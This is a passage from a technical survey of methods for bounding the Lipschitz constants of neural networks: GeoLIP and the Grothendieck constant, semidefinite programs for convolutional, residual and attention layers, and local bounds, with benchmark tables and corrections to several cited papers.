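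In the Euclidean case, the objective is the squared length of Ay, and its matrix has no negative eigenvalues. For such a matrix, replacing every r with arcsin(r) never lowers the objective. The random signs therefore average at least 2/π of the relaxation's value, and the best signs do at least as well. Taking the square root gives the factor √(π/2).

In the maximum norm, the arcsine can distort positive and negative terms by different amounts. Krivine's proof changes the vectors so that each relevant inner product r becomes sin(cr), where c = ln(1 + √2). The arcsine then cancels the sine, and the expected product of signs is exactly (2c/π)r. This gives K_G ≤ π/(2c) ≈ 1.782.

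The exact value of K_G is unknown. Davie and Reeds independently proved a lower bound of about 1.6769, which *The Grothendieck Constant is Strictly Larger than Davie-Reeds' Bound* (2026) raises slightly. *An Upper Bound on Grothendieck's Constant* (2026) lowers Krivine's upper bound by about 0.00001, and *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (2026) revises both bounds again. Even under the older bounds, the guarantee could improve by at most 6%.

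A better polynomial-time guarantee is unlikely. Wang, Prakriya and Jha cite proofs that approximating the mixed norm within a smaller factor is NP-hard in the Euclidean case. In the maximum-norm case, the proof also assumes the unique games conjecture, an unproven claim about how hard certain constraint problems are. These results carry over to networks because giving each neuron a twin with the opposite input weights makes the formal constant equal to a mixed norm. The network h has this form, and its ratio is √2. The second order is exact for h, but if the conjecture holds and P ≠ NP, no fixed order can lower the worst-case factor over all networks.

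The guarantee also covers other methods. Wang, Prakriya and Jha show that LipSDP-Neuron is the dual of the Euclidean relaxation when there is one hidden layer, so if the network also has one output, LipSDP-Neuron's bound is at most 25.4% above the formal constant. The same limit applies to ECLipsE, which solves LipSDP-Neuron exactly in this case. For one hidden layer, the relaxations of Chen and colleagues include all of GeoLIP's constraints, so the factor K_G applies to them too.

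None of this limits the ratio to the true constant L. When b_1 = b_2, g has L = 0 but a nonzero formal constant.

### Measured looseness with one hidden layer

On trained MNIST classifiers, GeoLIP's bounds were much tighter than in the worst case. With 8 and 16 hidden neurons, they were less than 6% above the formal constant, and less than 0.1% above it in the Euclidean norm. With 256 neurons, the Euclidean bound was 27% above the largest sampled gradient norm, but part of this gap may come from the sampling.

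GeoLIP also gives a tighter bound than converting a Euclidean bound to the maximum norm. With 256 neurons, GeoLIP gives 425, while the converted LipSDP-Neuron bound is about 521. Even the converted bound is only about half of LiPopt's degree-2 bound.

The form of the program greatly affects the running time. For 256 neurons, GeoLIP took 71 seconds per class when it optimized over unit vectors and 976 seconds in the dual form, which optimizes multipliers. In the Euclidean norm, the unit-vector form took 4.1 seconds and LipSDP-Neuron took 758 seconds, and both gave the same bound of 18.59. One likely reason is that the unit-vector form needs a matrix with only 257 rows, while the LipSDP matrix also has a row for each of the 784 inputs.

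### What deeper networks lose

With two hidden layers, the formal constant becomes the maximum of a polynomial with three variables in each term, and Grothendieck's inequality no longer applies. No one knows whether any polynomial-time method can approximate the general version of this problem within a constant factor. The polynomials that come from networks have additional structure, but Wang, Prakriya and Jha found no way to use it to prove an approximation guarantee.

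They extend GeoLIP to deeper networks through its dual form. The program uses the same slope inequalities as LipSDP-Neuron, with one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP limits the total length of the input change, whereas GeoLIP limits each coordinate separately:

Δx_j² ≤ 1, with a multiplier τ_j ≥ 0 for each input j.

This gives a valid bound at any depth, and it also works for activations such as the sigmoid.

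The layer recursion can likewise start from a diagonal matrix M_0 with positive entries τ_j instead of from I. Then √(‖G_l‖·Σ_j τ_j) bounds the Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm for a network with one output. Setting every τ_j to 1 gives the usual conversion from the Euclidean norm. A better choice of τ_j could make the fast formulas useful for this norm on networks too large for GeoLIP.

Wang, Prakriya and Jha tested the deeper version on MNIST classifiers with 64 neurons in each hidden layer:

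| Hidden layers | GeoLIP | Product bound | Largest sampled gradient norm | GeoLIP, seconds per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 529 | 9,024 | 312 | 121 |
| 6 | 5,157 | 14.2 million | 1,169 | 284 |
| 7 | 8,327 | 82.4 million | 1,131 | 330 |

The normalized bound falls from 0.06 with two hidden layers to 0.0001 with seven, mainly because the product bound becomes extremely loose in the maximum norm. Over the same range, the ratio of GeoLIP's bound to the largest sampled gradient norm rises from 1.7 to 7.4. This ratio may grow because the relaxation is looser, because more activation patterns are impossible, or because the samples miss the steepest regions. The experiments do not separate these explanations, and checking every pattern is not feasible for networks of this size.

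## Do the methods extend to convolutional, residual and attention networks?

Semidefinite programs extend to convolutional and residual networks, although published tests cover only fairly small image classifiers. No semidefinite program appears to bound the Lipschitz constant of attention, the central operation in transformers, and the polynomial methods do not cover it either.

### Why a full matrix is the wrong description

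A convolutional layer applies the same small array of weights, called the kernel, at every position in an image. Each position holds several numbers, called channels. A layer with a 3 × 3 kernel that turns a 32 × 32 colour image with 3 channels into a 32 × 32 grid with 64 channels has 1,728 weights. Written as an ordinary weight matrix, the same layer has 65,536 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 201 million entries, of which more than 99% are zero.

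The standard methods still lead to very large problems despite the zeros. LipSDP-Neuron has 65,536 multipliers for this layer alone, so an interior-point solver may need about 34 GB to store its system of equations. The SDP that ECLipsE solves for this layer would have 131,072 rows. From the second layer on, ECLipsE-Fast uses the inverse of M_1, which is generally dense and would also take 34 GB to store. Even LipDiff, which has been applied to image classifiers, has one multiplier for every neuron at every position.

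### A convolution as a dynamical system

*Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2022) describes a one-dimensional convolution more compactly, as a system that reads its input step by step and holds the last few inputs in its state. For a kernel of length r and c input channels, the state has (r − 1)c numbers, however long the signal is.

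The kernel (1, 1) gives the simplest example. Let u_k be the input difference between two runs at step k, and let x_k = u_{k−1} be the state. The output difference is y_k = u_k + x_k, and

2x_k² + 4u_k² − 2x_{k+1}² − y_k² = (u_k − x_k)² ≥ 0.

The term 2x_k² acts as energy stored in the state. At every step, the squared output plus the change in stored energy is at most four times the squared input. When we add up all the steps, the stored energy cancels except for the first and last terms. The first is zero because the signal begins with zero padding, and the last can be dropped because it is nonnegative. So Σy_k² ≤ 4Σu_k², and the Lipschitz constant is at most 2.

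This is a dissipativity inequality, and one 2 × 2 matrix condition proves it for signals of every length. The resulting bound is somewhat loose for short signals. The exact constant for length N is 2cos(π/(2N + 1)), which rises from 1.618 for N = 2 to 1.978 for N = 10.

For a full layer, a matrix P measures the stored energy, and a matrix Q_i measures the output difference of layer i at each position. Adding the slope inequalities of the activations gives a condition that is linear in P, Q_{i−1}, Q_i and the multipliers. This condition guarantees that the layer's total output difference, measured with Q_i, is no larger than the previous layer's, measured with Q_{i−1}. Setting Q_0 = ρI and the last matrix to I gives ‖Δy‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², so √ρ bounds L. The matrices Q_i play the same role as M_i in the layer recursion, but the solver chooses them all together, so greedy choices do not loosen the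 bound.

The small size depends on using the same Q_i at every position, with no terms linking different positions, and on sharing one multiplier per channel across all positions. LipSDP has a separate multiplier at each position, so it can give a tighter bound.

Pauli and colleagues compared the new method with LipSDP on a random network with three convolutional layers. LipSDP was tighter on short inputs, but its running time rose sharply with input length, and the new method outperformed LipSDP-Layer on inputs longer than 15 steps. On six networks that also had pooling and fully connected layers, the new method's bounds were comparable to LipSDP's and took far less time to compute.

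### Images, strides and pooling

Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, extend the idea to images with a program called GLipSDP. A two-dimensional convolution needs two states, one carrying information down the image and the other across it. For the layer with 3 input and 64 output channels, these states have 128 and 6 entries. Adding the channels gives a constraint matrix with 201 rows at any image size, while the LipSDP matrix for the same layer has 68,608 rows.

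Other common layers fit into the chain as follows:

- A convolution with stride s moves its kernel s pixels at a time. GLipSDP stacks each s × s patch of pixels into one position with s² times as many channels, which turns the layer into an ordinary convolution.
- Average pooling replaces a patch with its mean. For non-overlapping 2 × 2 patches its Lipschitz constant is ½, and Q_i can be any positive definite matrix.
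- Maximum pooling keeps the largest value in each patch. Its constant is 1 if the patches do not overlap, but Q_i must be diagonal, so it can no longer record how differences in separate channels combine.

The size of the constraint depends on image size again where the network flattens its last grid into a vector for a fully connected layer. If that grid has 8 × 8 positions with 64 channels and the next layer has 512 neurons, the constraint has 4,608 rows.

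Pauli and colleagues ran GLipSDP with Mosek on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. GLipSDP ran out of memory on the two networks marked "split", so they cut these networks into pieces and multiplied the bounds for the pieces. The lower bounds in the table are empirical.

| Network | Product bound | GLipSDP | Normalized bound | Lower bound | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 (2 convolutional, 3 fully connected layers) | 15.86 | 12.25 | 0.77 | 3.61 | 99 |
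| MNIST, 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 10.89 | 6.73 | 0.62 | 3.39 | 360 |
| MNIST, 4 convolutional, 3 fully connected (split) | 55.24 | 22.24 | 0.40 | 5.08 | 14,573 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional, 2 fully connected (split) | 2,057 | 1,273 | 0.62 | 31.1 | 26,857 |

On the second network, LipSDP ran out of memory even though the network is small. Running LipSDP on the network in pieces took 7,526 seconds and gave a looser bound than GLipSDP. But on the CIFAR-10 network, GLipSDP took over seven hours and still gave a looser bound than LipLT, which solves no SDP and returned 787. This is probably due in part to cutting the network into pieces.

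The restrictions on Q_i also loosen the bounds. When Pauli and colleagues cut LeNet-5 into pieces for both methods, LipSDP gave 15.09 on MNIST and GLipSDP gave 15.62, even though the LipSDP version had more cuts. On CIFAR-10 the values were 99.8 and 107.7. In two dimensions, keeping the stored energies of the two states separate can loosen the bound further. Solving layer by layer does not. On purely convolutional networks with up to 16 layers, GLipSDP gave the same bounds as an earlier version with one large constraint, and its speed advantage grew with depth.

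### Cutting the image into tiles

*Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (Sulehman and Mu, 2024) keeps LipSDP but applies it to smaller networks. It divides the output grid of a convolutional block into d × d tiles. Each tile depends only on a patch of the input, so it defines a smaller network, and several processors can bound these networks in parallel. If the pieces are still too large, the method also cuts between layers and multiplies the resulting bounds.

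The difficult step is recombining the tiles, because neighbouring patches overlap. Suppose piece j has constant L_j and reads the patch x_j. Then

‖ΔF‖² ≤ Σ_j L_j² ‖Δx_j‖².

No patch changes by more than the whole input, so L is at most the square root of ΣL_j². If each pixel lies in at most p patches, then Σ‖Δx_j‖² ≤ p‖Δx‖², so L is also at most √p times the largest L_j.

Sulehman and Mu use a smaller value, the fourth root of ΣL_j⁴. This is correct for patches that do not overlap, but in their proof they count a shared pixel once for every patch that contains it, which overstates the input change. The formula fails for F(x) = (x, x), whose two pieces each have constant 1. It gives 1.19, but the true constant is √2, about 1.41.

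The reported figures therefore need a correction. With four tiles, the square-root rule can exceed the published formula by a factor of up to √2 for each group of layers. For an MNIST network with two convolutional layers, Sulehman and Mu report a bound of 65.84 after 864 seconds, compared with a product bound of 91.31. The ratio is 1.39, so the correction could eliminate the improvement. For a CIFAR-10 network with about 17,000 hidden neurons, they report 1.48 million after 445 seconds, compared with 373 million, and an improvement that large would remain after several such corrections.

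The tiled values can be compared with LipSDP on the uncut network only for very small blocks. On three blocks with two convolutional layers, they were 21% to 28% higher than LipSDP's, even before any correction. The weight matrices in these blocks have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, and one of the tiled values exceeded it at 1.03.

In a test on seven-layer networks with 10 × 10 inputs, tiling reduced the solving time by 55% on average compared with splitting the network only between layers. Smaller tiles make the pieces easier to solve, but they loosened the bound in a test on a ten-layer block.

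### Skip connections

A residual network adds a layer's input back to its output, which helps very deep networks train. This skip connection breaks the pattern that chordal splitting and the layer recursion use. Take z_1 = φ(W_1 x), z_2 = φ(W_2(z_1 + x)) and the output W_3 z_2. The slope inequality for the second layer now contains Δx as well as Δz_1, so the LipSDP matrix becomes

```
[  I              −½ W_1^T Λ_1    −½ W_2^T Λ_2       ]
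[ −½ Λ_1 W_1       Λ_1            −½ W_2^T Λ_2       ]
[ −½ Λ_2 W_2      −½ Λ_2 W_2       Λ_2 − F W_3^T W_3 ]
```

The corner blocks, which were zero before, now link the input directly to the second layer. With a skip connection around every layer, each layer depends directly on all earlier ones, and the matrix no longer has any zero blocks.

Treating each skip and the layers it bypasses as one unit restores the chain. For a block y = u + Vφ(Wu + b), let v be the output of the activations. GLipSDP then requires that

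Δu^T Q_{i−1} Δu + Δv^T Λ_i Δv − Δv^T Λ_i W Δu ≥ (Δu + VΔv)^T Q_i (Δu + VΔv)

for all Δu and Δv. As in LipSDP, it follows that the difference cannot grow when measured with the Q matrices. The condition is linear in the unknowns, and only neighbouring blocks share one.

The usual norm bound for a residual block is 1 + ‖V‖·‖W‖, a special case of a formula in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023). This bound does not account for cancellation between the two paths. For y = u − φ(u), it gives 2, although the slope of this function is always 0 or 1. The semidefinite condition gives the correct value of 1, because with Q_{i−1} = Q_i = 1 and a multiplier of 2, its left side minus its right side is Δv², which is never negative.

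Pauli and colleagues tested GLipSDP on two 18-layer residual networks for MNIST. For the fully connected network, with 64 neurons per layer, GLipSDP returned a bound of 13.64 in 229 seconds, and the product bound was 25.97. The empirical lower bound was 13.32, so the GLipSDP bound is at most 2.4% too large. For the convolutional network, with 16 channels, GLipSDP returned 101.4 in 89 seconds, and the product bound was 343.1. The empirical lower bound was 15.3. The gap between the GLipSDP bound and the lower bound may come from the restrictions on convolutions, from max pooling or from a weak lower bound.

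No one appears to have computed a semidefinite or polynomial bound for a residual network of the size that people use for ImageNet. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) puts all the residual layers into one SDP. Its bounds are tighter than the product bound, but its running time grows more steeply with network size than it does for networks without skip connections. The closed-form rules in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* start from the tridiagonal matrix, and the paper tests them only on fully connected networks.

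### Attention

An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of linear transforms of all the tokens. The softmax function produces the weights by turning dot products between transformed tokens into positive numbers that sum to 1. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant when the inputs are unbounded.

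Three one-dimensional tokens, 0, t and −t, show why. Suppose the weight of token x_j in the average for token x_i is proportional to exp(x_i x_j). The first token is 0, so all three tokens have equal weight in its average and its output is 0. Increasing the first token slightly shifts weight from −t to t, which moves the average more when t is larger. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is (2t² + 1)/3, which is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100.

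*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½, so softmax is not the source of the problem. Softmax is also the gradient of a convex function. Together, these facts give 2‖Δp‖² ≤ Δs·Δp for scores s and attention weights p, an inequality much like the one LipSDP uses for a neuron.

Attention is difficult for these methods because it multiplies two factors, q and k, that both change with the input. Their product changes by qΔk + kΔq + ΔqΔk, which depends on q and k themselves. LipSDP uses only differences, so it cannot bound this expression. The polynomial methods described earlier also fail without modification, because they assign each neuron its own derivative, whereas a softmax weight depends on all the scores.

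Limiting the size of the tokens makes the constant finite, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds rely on such a limit. One example comes from *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025). For queries q, keys k and values v, the transformed tokens that enter the attention formula, it proves the bound

max(1, ‖v‖·max(‖q‖, ‖k‖))

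in suitably scaled norms. This is a formula for one operation. Extending it to a whole transformer means adding and multiplying the constants of the parts, with the same kind of looseness as the product bound.

Recent optimization-based work on attention does not bound the Lipschitz constant. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses conic programs, a class that includes SDPs, to bound the output over a limited set of inputs. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact extreme of a weighted sum of softmax outputs when each score lies in a known interval. The extreme lies at a corner of the box formed by these intervals, and after sorting, only about as many corners as there are tokens need checking. This tightens certificates for small attention models on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

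Another option is to replace the dot product with a score based on the negative squared distance between transformed tokens. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that this can make attention Lipschitz on all inputs, but that the bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. It also reports that no transformer is known to have certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

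## How much tighter do scalable bounds become on a limited set of inputs?

On a small enough region around one input, a scalable bound can fall by many orders of magnitude and match the true Lipschitz constant on that region. On larger regions the gain is often modest, and in deep networks it shrinks abruptly as the region grows.

The local Lipschitz constant of a region is the smallest L for which the Lipschitz inequality holds for all pairs of inputs inside it. A local bound is enough to certify a decision about one image, as long as all inputs within the certified distance of that image lie in the region.

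### Narrower slope intervals

Restricting the network's inputs to a region also restricts the range of inputs to each neuron. A ReLU is always active, with slope 1, if its input stays positive throughout the region, and always inactive, with slope 0, if its input stays negative. Only the undetermined neurons, whose input can have either sign, keep the slope interval [0,1].

The example network f(x) = φ(2x_1) + 2φ(x_2) has a global Lipschitz constant of √8, about 2.828. If x_1 stays between 1 and 2 and x_2 between −2 and −1, the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive, so f(x) = 2x_1 and the constant falls to 2.

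For a neuron with slopes in [α, β], the LipSDP inequality becomes

(t − αs)(t − βs) ≤ 0,

where s and t are again the differences in the neuron's input and output. If both slopes are 1, this forces t = s, and if both are 0, it forces t = 0. The relaxation therefore loses nothing at a determined neuron.

*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) uses such intervals in a single large SDP, Local-LipSDP. Each neuron's range comes from enclosing the activation functions between straight lines, layer by layer. On an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons, the local bound around one test image was 6.75, compared with a global bound of 14.38. The tighter bound raised the certified change per pixel from 0.028 to 0.059.

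On a random ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, Local-LipSDP also gave tighter bounds than two other local methods, FastLip and a linear relaxation of the exact mixed-integer program. But it uses the same large matrix as LipSDP, so it has the same limit on network size.

### Carrying the region from layer to layer

ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the local method of Xu and Sivaranjani, computes the slope intervals during the layer recursion. The region is a ball of radius r around a centre x_c. The algorithm runs x_c through the network and repeats four steps at each hidden layer i:

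1. It computes the diagonal of G_i = W_i M_{i−1}^{-1} W_i^T. The square root of entry j bounds the Lipschitz constant of neuron j's input.
2. It multiplies this square root by r. Neuron j's input stays within that distance of its value at x_c.
3. It takes the smallest and largest slope of the activation function over this range.
4. It chooses Λ_i with the new slopes and computes M_i.

The first layer's ranges require no slope information because M_0 = I. Each later range depends only on slopes established in earlier steps, so all the intervals are valid.

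For the example network, a ball of radius r = 0.71 around (1.5, −1.5) contains the square region above. The first neuron's input stays between about 1.6 and 4.4, and the second's between about −2.2 and −0.8. Neither range includes zero, so both neurons are determined and the bound is 2. Once r exceeds 1.5, both ranges cross zero and the bound jumps back to √8. The true constant also jumps, because the ball then contains points where both neurons are active.

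Slopes with a positive lower limit change the matrix condition. Let the diagonal matrices A_i and B_i hold the lower and upper slopes of layer i, and let C_i be their average. With two hidden layers, the matrix is

```
[ I + W_1^T A_1 B_1 Λ_1 W_1   −W_1^T C_1 Λ_1                  0                  ]
[ −Λ_1 C_1 W_1                 Λ_1 + W_2^T A_2 B_2 Λ_2 W_2   −W_2^T C_2 Λ_2      ]
[ 0                           −Λ_2 C_2 W_2                    Λ_2 − F W_3^T W_3  ]
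```

It is still block-tridiagonal, so elimination works as before. The recursion becomes

K_i = M_{i−1} + W_i^T A_i B_i Λ_i W_i,
M_i = Λ_i − Λ_i C_i W_i K_i^{-1} W_i^T C_i Λ_i.

With slopes in [0,1], K_i equals M_{i−1} and the formula reduces to the global recursion. Otherwise K_i contains the unknown Λ_i, so Xu and Sivaranjani keep it as a block of the small SDP, which maximizes c subject to

```
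[ Λ_i − c W_{i+1}^T W_{i+1}    Λ_i C_i W_i ]
[ W_i^T C_i Λ_i                K_i         ]
```

having only positive eigenvalues. Every entry is linear in Λ_i and c. The price is a larger matrix in the first layer, because K_1 has one row per network input. For MNIST images and 128 neurons, the first small SDP has 912 rows, compared with 256 in ECLipsE.

### Three variants

The variants differ only in how they choose Λ_i:

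- Acc solves the small SDP with one multiplier per neuron.
- Fast solves it with one multiplier per layer, which leaves two unknowns.
- CF uses the closed-form multiplier of ECLipsE-Gen-CF.

The other steps, including the ranges, the slopes, M_i and the final norm, are direct calculations in every variant. CF is by far the fastest but discards much of the local information. Its formula requires one end of each slope interval to be 0, so the interval [1,1] of an always-active ReLU must be widened back to [0,1], and only the inactive neurons still tighten the bound.

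If every neuron in a layer is determined, the layer is linear on the region. The algorithm then skips choosing multipliers and multiplies the two neighbouring weight matrices together, with the known slopes between them. If every layer is linear on the region, the result is the norm of the network's gradient matrix, which is the exact local Lipschitz constant.

### Results on random networks

Xu and Sivaranjani first tested 20 random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons, on a ball of radius 1. Acc was looser than the global LipSDP-Neuron bound on 11 of them, even though it used local information.

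The likely reason is the loss from choosing multipliers one layer at a time, which was much larger here than the 1% in the earlier ECLipsE benchmark. ECLipsE's global bound was 1.2 to 1.4 times LipSDP-Neuron's at 5 layers and 4.2 to 9.1 times at 25 layers. The networks here had two outputs instead of one and much lower normalized bounds. Narrower slope ranges can never loosen the optimal bound when all multipliers are chosen jointly, but this is not guaranteed when they are chosen layer by layer. On three networks, Acc was slightly looser than global ECLipsE.

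The speed advantage remained. With 25 layers of 60 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took 417 seconds, Acc 36, Fast 34 and CF 0.3.

A second test used 20 larger networks with the ELU activation, which equals v for positive v and γ(e^v − 1) for negative v. The input region was the same, and the time limit was one hour. For comparison, Xu and Sivaranjani split the networks into 10-layer pieces and bounded each piece with global LipSDP-Neuron on three processors. The table shows five of the 20 networks.

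| Layers | Neurons per layer | Split LipSDP-Neuron, global | ECLipsE, global | Acc | Fast | CF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 60 | 1.29 | 3.21 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 28.6 |
| 40 | 100 | 443 | 844 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 467 | 28,903 |
| 60 | 100 | 5,743 | 12,623 | 6,496 | 13,917 | 2.2 × 10⁶ |
| 60 | 120 | 360 | 767 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 329 | 116,706 |
| 70 | 120 | 32,328 | 67,676 | 4,764 | 52,767 | 2.8 × 10⁷ |

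On 12 of the 20 networks, Acc's bound was below 0.01, so the output barely changes anywhere in the region. On the other eight, the bound was between 55 and 37,259, and on five of those it was looser than the split global bound. GLipSDP, which is also global but chooses its matrices jointly, gave a bound of 3.4 on a 60-layer network of width 60, compared with 55 for Acc.

On the largest network, with 70 layers of 120 neurons, Acc took 1,431 seconds, Fast 352 and CF 3.4. Split LipSDP-Neuron took 1,604 seconds.

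The paper's explicit ELU formula is wrong. It gives γ as the lower slope on a negative range, but the slope there is γe^v, which falls towards 0 as v decreases. With the usual setting γ = 1, every neuron would be treated as linear and the bound would be the same for every radius. The ELU bounds for MNIST below do change with the radius, so the code probably uses the paper's general rule, which correctly takes the smallest and largest slopes over the range.

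Neither test includes Local-LipSDP or the methods that bound local constants by propagating ranges, so it is unclear how ECLipsE-Gen-Local compares with other local methods.

### What happens as the region shrinks

The next experiment varied the radius on three random networks with 128 neurons per layer and the leaky ReLU, whose slope is 0.01 or 1. The table gives Acc's bounds.

| Radius | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
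| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 12.2 | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.4 × 10⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1/5 | 1.6 | 8.5 × 10⁴ | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1/25 | 0.95 | 0.0090 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/125 | 0.30 | 0.0021 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.0022 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1/3,125 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gradient norm at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Product bound | 67 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10²¹ |

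The gradient norm at the centre is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. At the smallest radius, Acc's bound matches it to the printed precision on all three networks.

On the 30-layer network, the bound fell by a factor of about 9 million when the radius r shrank from 1/5 to 1/25. A feedback effect explains such jumps. The width of a neuron's range is proportional to both r and the Lipschitz bound on all the layers before it. If that bound grows by half in each layer, the ranges are more than 3,000 times wider after 20 layers. Once the ranges cross the kinks of most neurons, those neurons are undetermined and the bound keeps growing at nearly its global rate, which makes the next ranges wider still. On a smaller region, determined neurons keep the bound low and the later ranges narrow.

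This is why the local advantage disappears on large regions, and why deeper networks can lose it completely. At radius 1/25, Acc's bound is 4 to 6 times the gradient norm at all three depths. At radius 1/5, it is 7 times the gradient norm with 5 layers, but 55 million times with 30. Part of that gap may come from the network being steeper elsewhere in the ball.

On the 30-layer network, the bound rises slightly as the radius shrinks from 1/125 to 1/625. This doesn't matter, because a bound for a larger ball also holds for any smaller ball inside it. Fast needed a smaller region than Acc before its bound dropped sharply. On this network, Fast's bound was still 67,500 at radius 1/25 but fell to 0.0069 at 1/125.

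CF's bound was still about 600,000 at the smallest radius. Acc's exact match suggests that every neuron was determined at that radius. If so, multiplying the linear layers together would have given CF the same value as Acc, so the CF runs apparently skipped that step.

### Certified distances on MNIST

The local gain was smaller for trained networks. Xu and Sivaranjani used Fast on two MNIST classifiers, each with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons. One was trained normally and the other with a penalty on large gradients. Both reached at least 98% accuracy.

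At radius ½, each network's bound was the same around all 20 test images to at least five digits, 78.71 for the ordinary network and 59.96 for the penalized one. The region was too large for local information to affect the bound. At radius 1/256, the bounds ranged from 14.6 to 21.1 for the ordinary network and from 5.5 to 9.7 for the penalized one.

A smaller region gives a tighter bound but limits the distance that the bound can certify. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore tried eight radii for each image and kept the largest certified distance. For the penalized network, this distance averaged 0.0122, 6.1 times the distance that the product bound certifies. Most of this gain is global, since the bound of 59.96 at radius ½ is already 3.9 times smaller than the product bound of 236.4. Local information contributed only a further factor of about 1.6.

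Even the improved certified distances are short. An attack that searched for misleading changes up to ½ in length, about 40 times the average certified distance, succeeded on only 4.25% of the test images.

### An application to power grids

In *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026) use local bounds to study what happens when a power line fails. Their network predicts a grid's voltages when all lines are working. To predict the voltages after a failure, they use the network's output to adjust the power entering the grid at the two ends of the failed line, run the network again, and repeat. The predictions converge if each round shrinks the difference between any two voltage estimates.

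The adjustment changes at most four of the network's inputs, so only the sensitivity to those inputs matters. Rahman and colleagues bounded this sensitivity by keeping only the corresponding columns of the first weight matrix and limiting the slopes to those that occur in the relevant region. The network had two hidden layers of 118 neurons, which was small enough for the full SDP. On a standard test grid with 118 nodes, the computed bounds met the convergence condition for 174 of 177 lines, and the method also converged in practice for the other three.

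These certificates need recomputing, however, because the slope intervals are too narrow. For an undetermined ReLU with inputs between l < 0 and u > 0, Rahman and colleagues set the upper slope limit to u/(u − l), the slope of a line lying above the ReLU on this range. This limit is less than 1, but the ReLU's slope between any two positive inputs is 1. The correct upper limit is therefore 1, and the true sensitivities may exceed the computed bounds.

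## Which method suits which size of network, and at what loss?

LipSDP-Neuron is usually practical for a network with one hidden layer. ECLipsE, or LipSDP applied to separate pieces of the network, suits deep, narrow networks. LipDiff suits image classifiers if the user checks its final value. The published losses are less certain than they look, because the networks in the most widely used benchmark seem unusually easy to bound.

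For each method, the table lists a large network it has handled. Sizes are hidden layers × neurons per layer, with the total number of hidden neurons in brackets.

| Method | Norm | Network | Time and hardware | Loss | Main source of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LipSDP-Neuron | Euclidean | 1 × 3,000 | 12 min | reference for the rows below | ignores biases |
| Chordal-LipSDP | Euclidean | 49 × 50 (2,450) | plotted only; 28 cores, 125 GB | none | none added |
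| LipSDP-Layer | Euclidean | 1 × 3,000 | 8 min | up to 97% | one multiplier per layer |
| LipSDP-Neuron in pieces | Euclidean | 500 layers (50,000) | 12 min | 1.5–2% above ECLipsE, or half of it | multiplies the pieces' bounds |
| ECLipsE | Euclidean | 99 × 100 (9,900) | 3 min, 16 GB laptop | about 1%, or a factor of 4 to 9 | chooses multipliers in order |
| ECLipsE-Fast | Euclidean | 49 × 1,000 (49,000) | 16 s, same laptop | up to 98% | one multiplier per layer, by formula |
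| ECLipsE-SN, -GC, -GCS, -Shift | Euclidean | 5,000 × 50 (250,000) | under 1 h, 16 GB laptop | GC: 17% above ECLipsE at 100 layers | fixed formulas |
| LipDiff | Euclidean | CIFAR-10 classifier (19,456) | 46 min, 80 GB GPU | 1–4.5% on MNIST; useless on some deep networks | unfinished optimization |
| CPLip | Euclidean | 19 × 40 (760) | 10 min, 16 GB laptop | disputed, see below | averages products of norms |
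| Rescaled product bound | Euclidean | 2 × 100 (200) | 31 s | 23% above ECLipsE | ignores signs |
| GLipSDP | Euclidean | CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional layers | 7.5 h, 32 GB laptop | 4–8% on LeNet-5 | restricted matrices, cuts |
| Tiled LipSDP | Euclidean | CIFAR-10 classifier (17,000) | 7 min | 21–28% before correction | overlapping tiles |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Acc | Euclidean, on a ball | 69 × 120 (8,280) | 24 min | none visible on tiny balls | wide slope ranges, ordered choice |
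| LiPopt | maximum | 300 + 100, pruned (400) | 16 GB machine | at most 5% above the exact value | low degree |
| Heuristic moment relaxation | maximum, on a box | 1 × 500 | 3.4 h, 8 GB laptop | at most 50% above the exact value | mostly first-order constraints |
| Sublevel hierarchy | maximum, on a box | 1 × 40 | 6 min | at most 19% above the exact value | few groups of variables |
| GeoLIP | maximum | 7 × 64 (448) | 6 min per class, 48 processors | 7.4 times the sampled gradient | vectors in place of signs |

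The rows differ in norm and time limit, so they do not form a ranking. The norm alone can change a bound by more than the choice of method. For the same MNIST classifier with 256 hidden neurons, the semidefinite relaxation gives 18.59 in the Euclidean norm and 425 in the maximum norm. The time limits range from 15 minutes to ten hours, so a failure may only mean that the authors stopped the run early.

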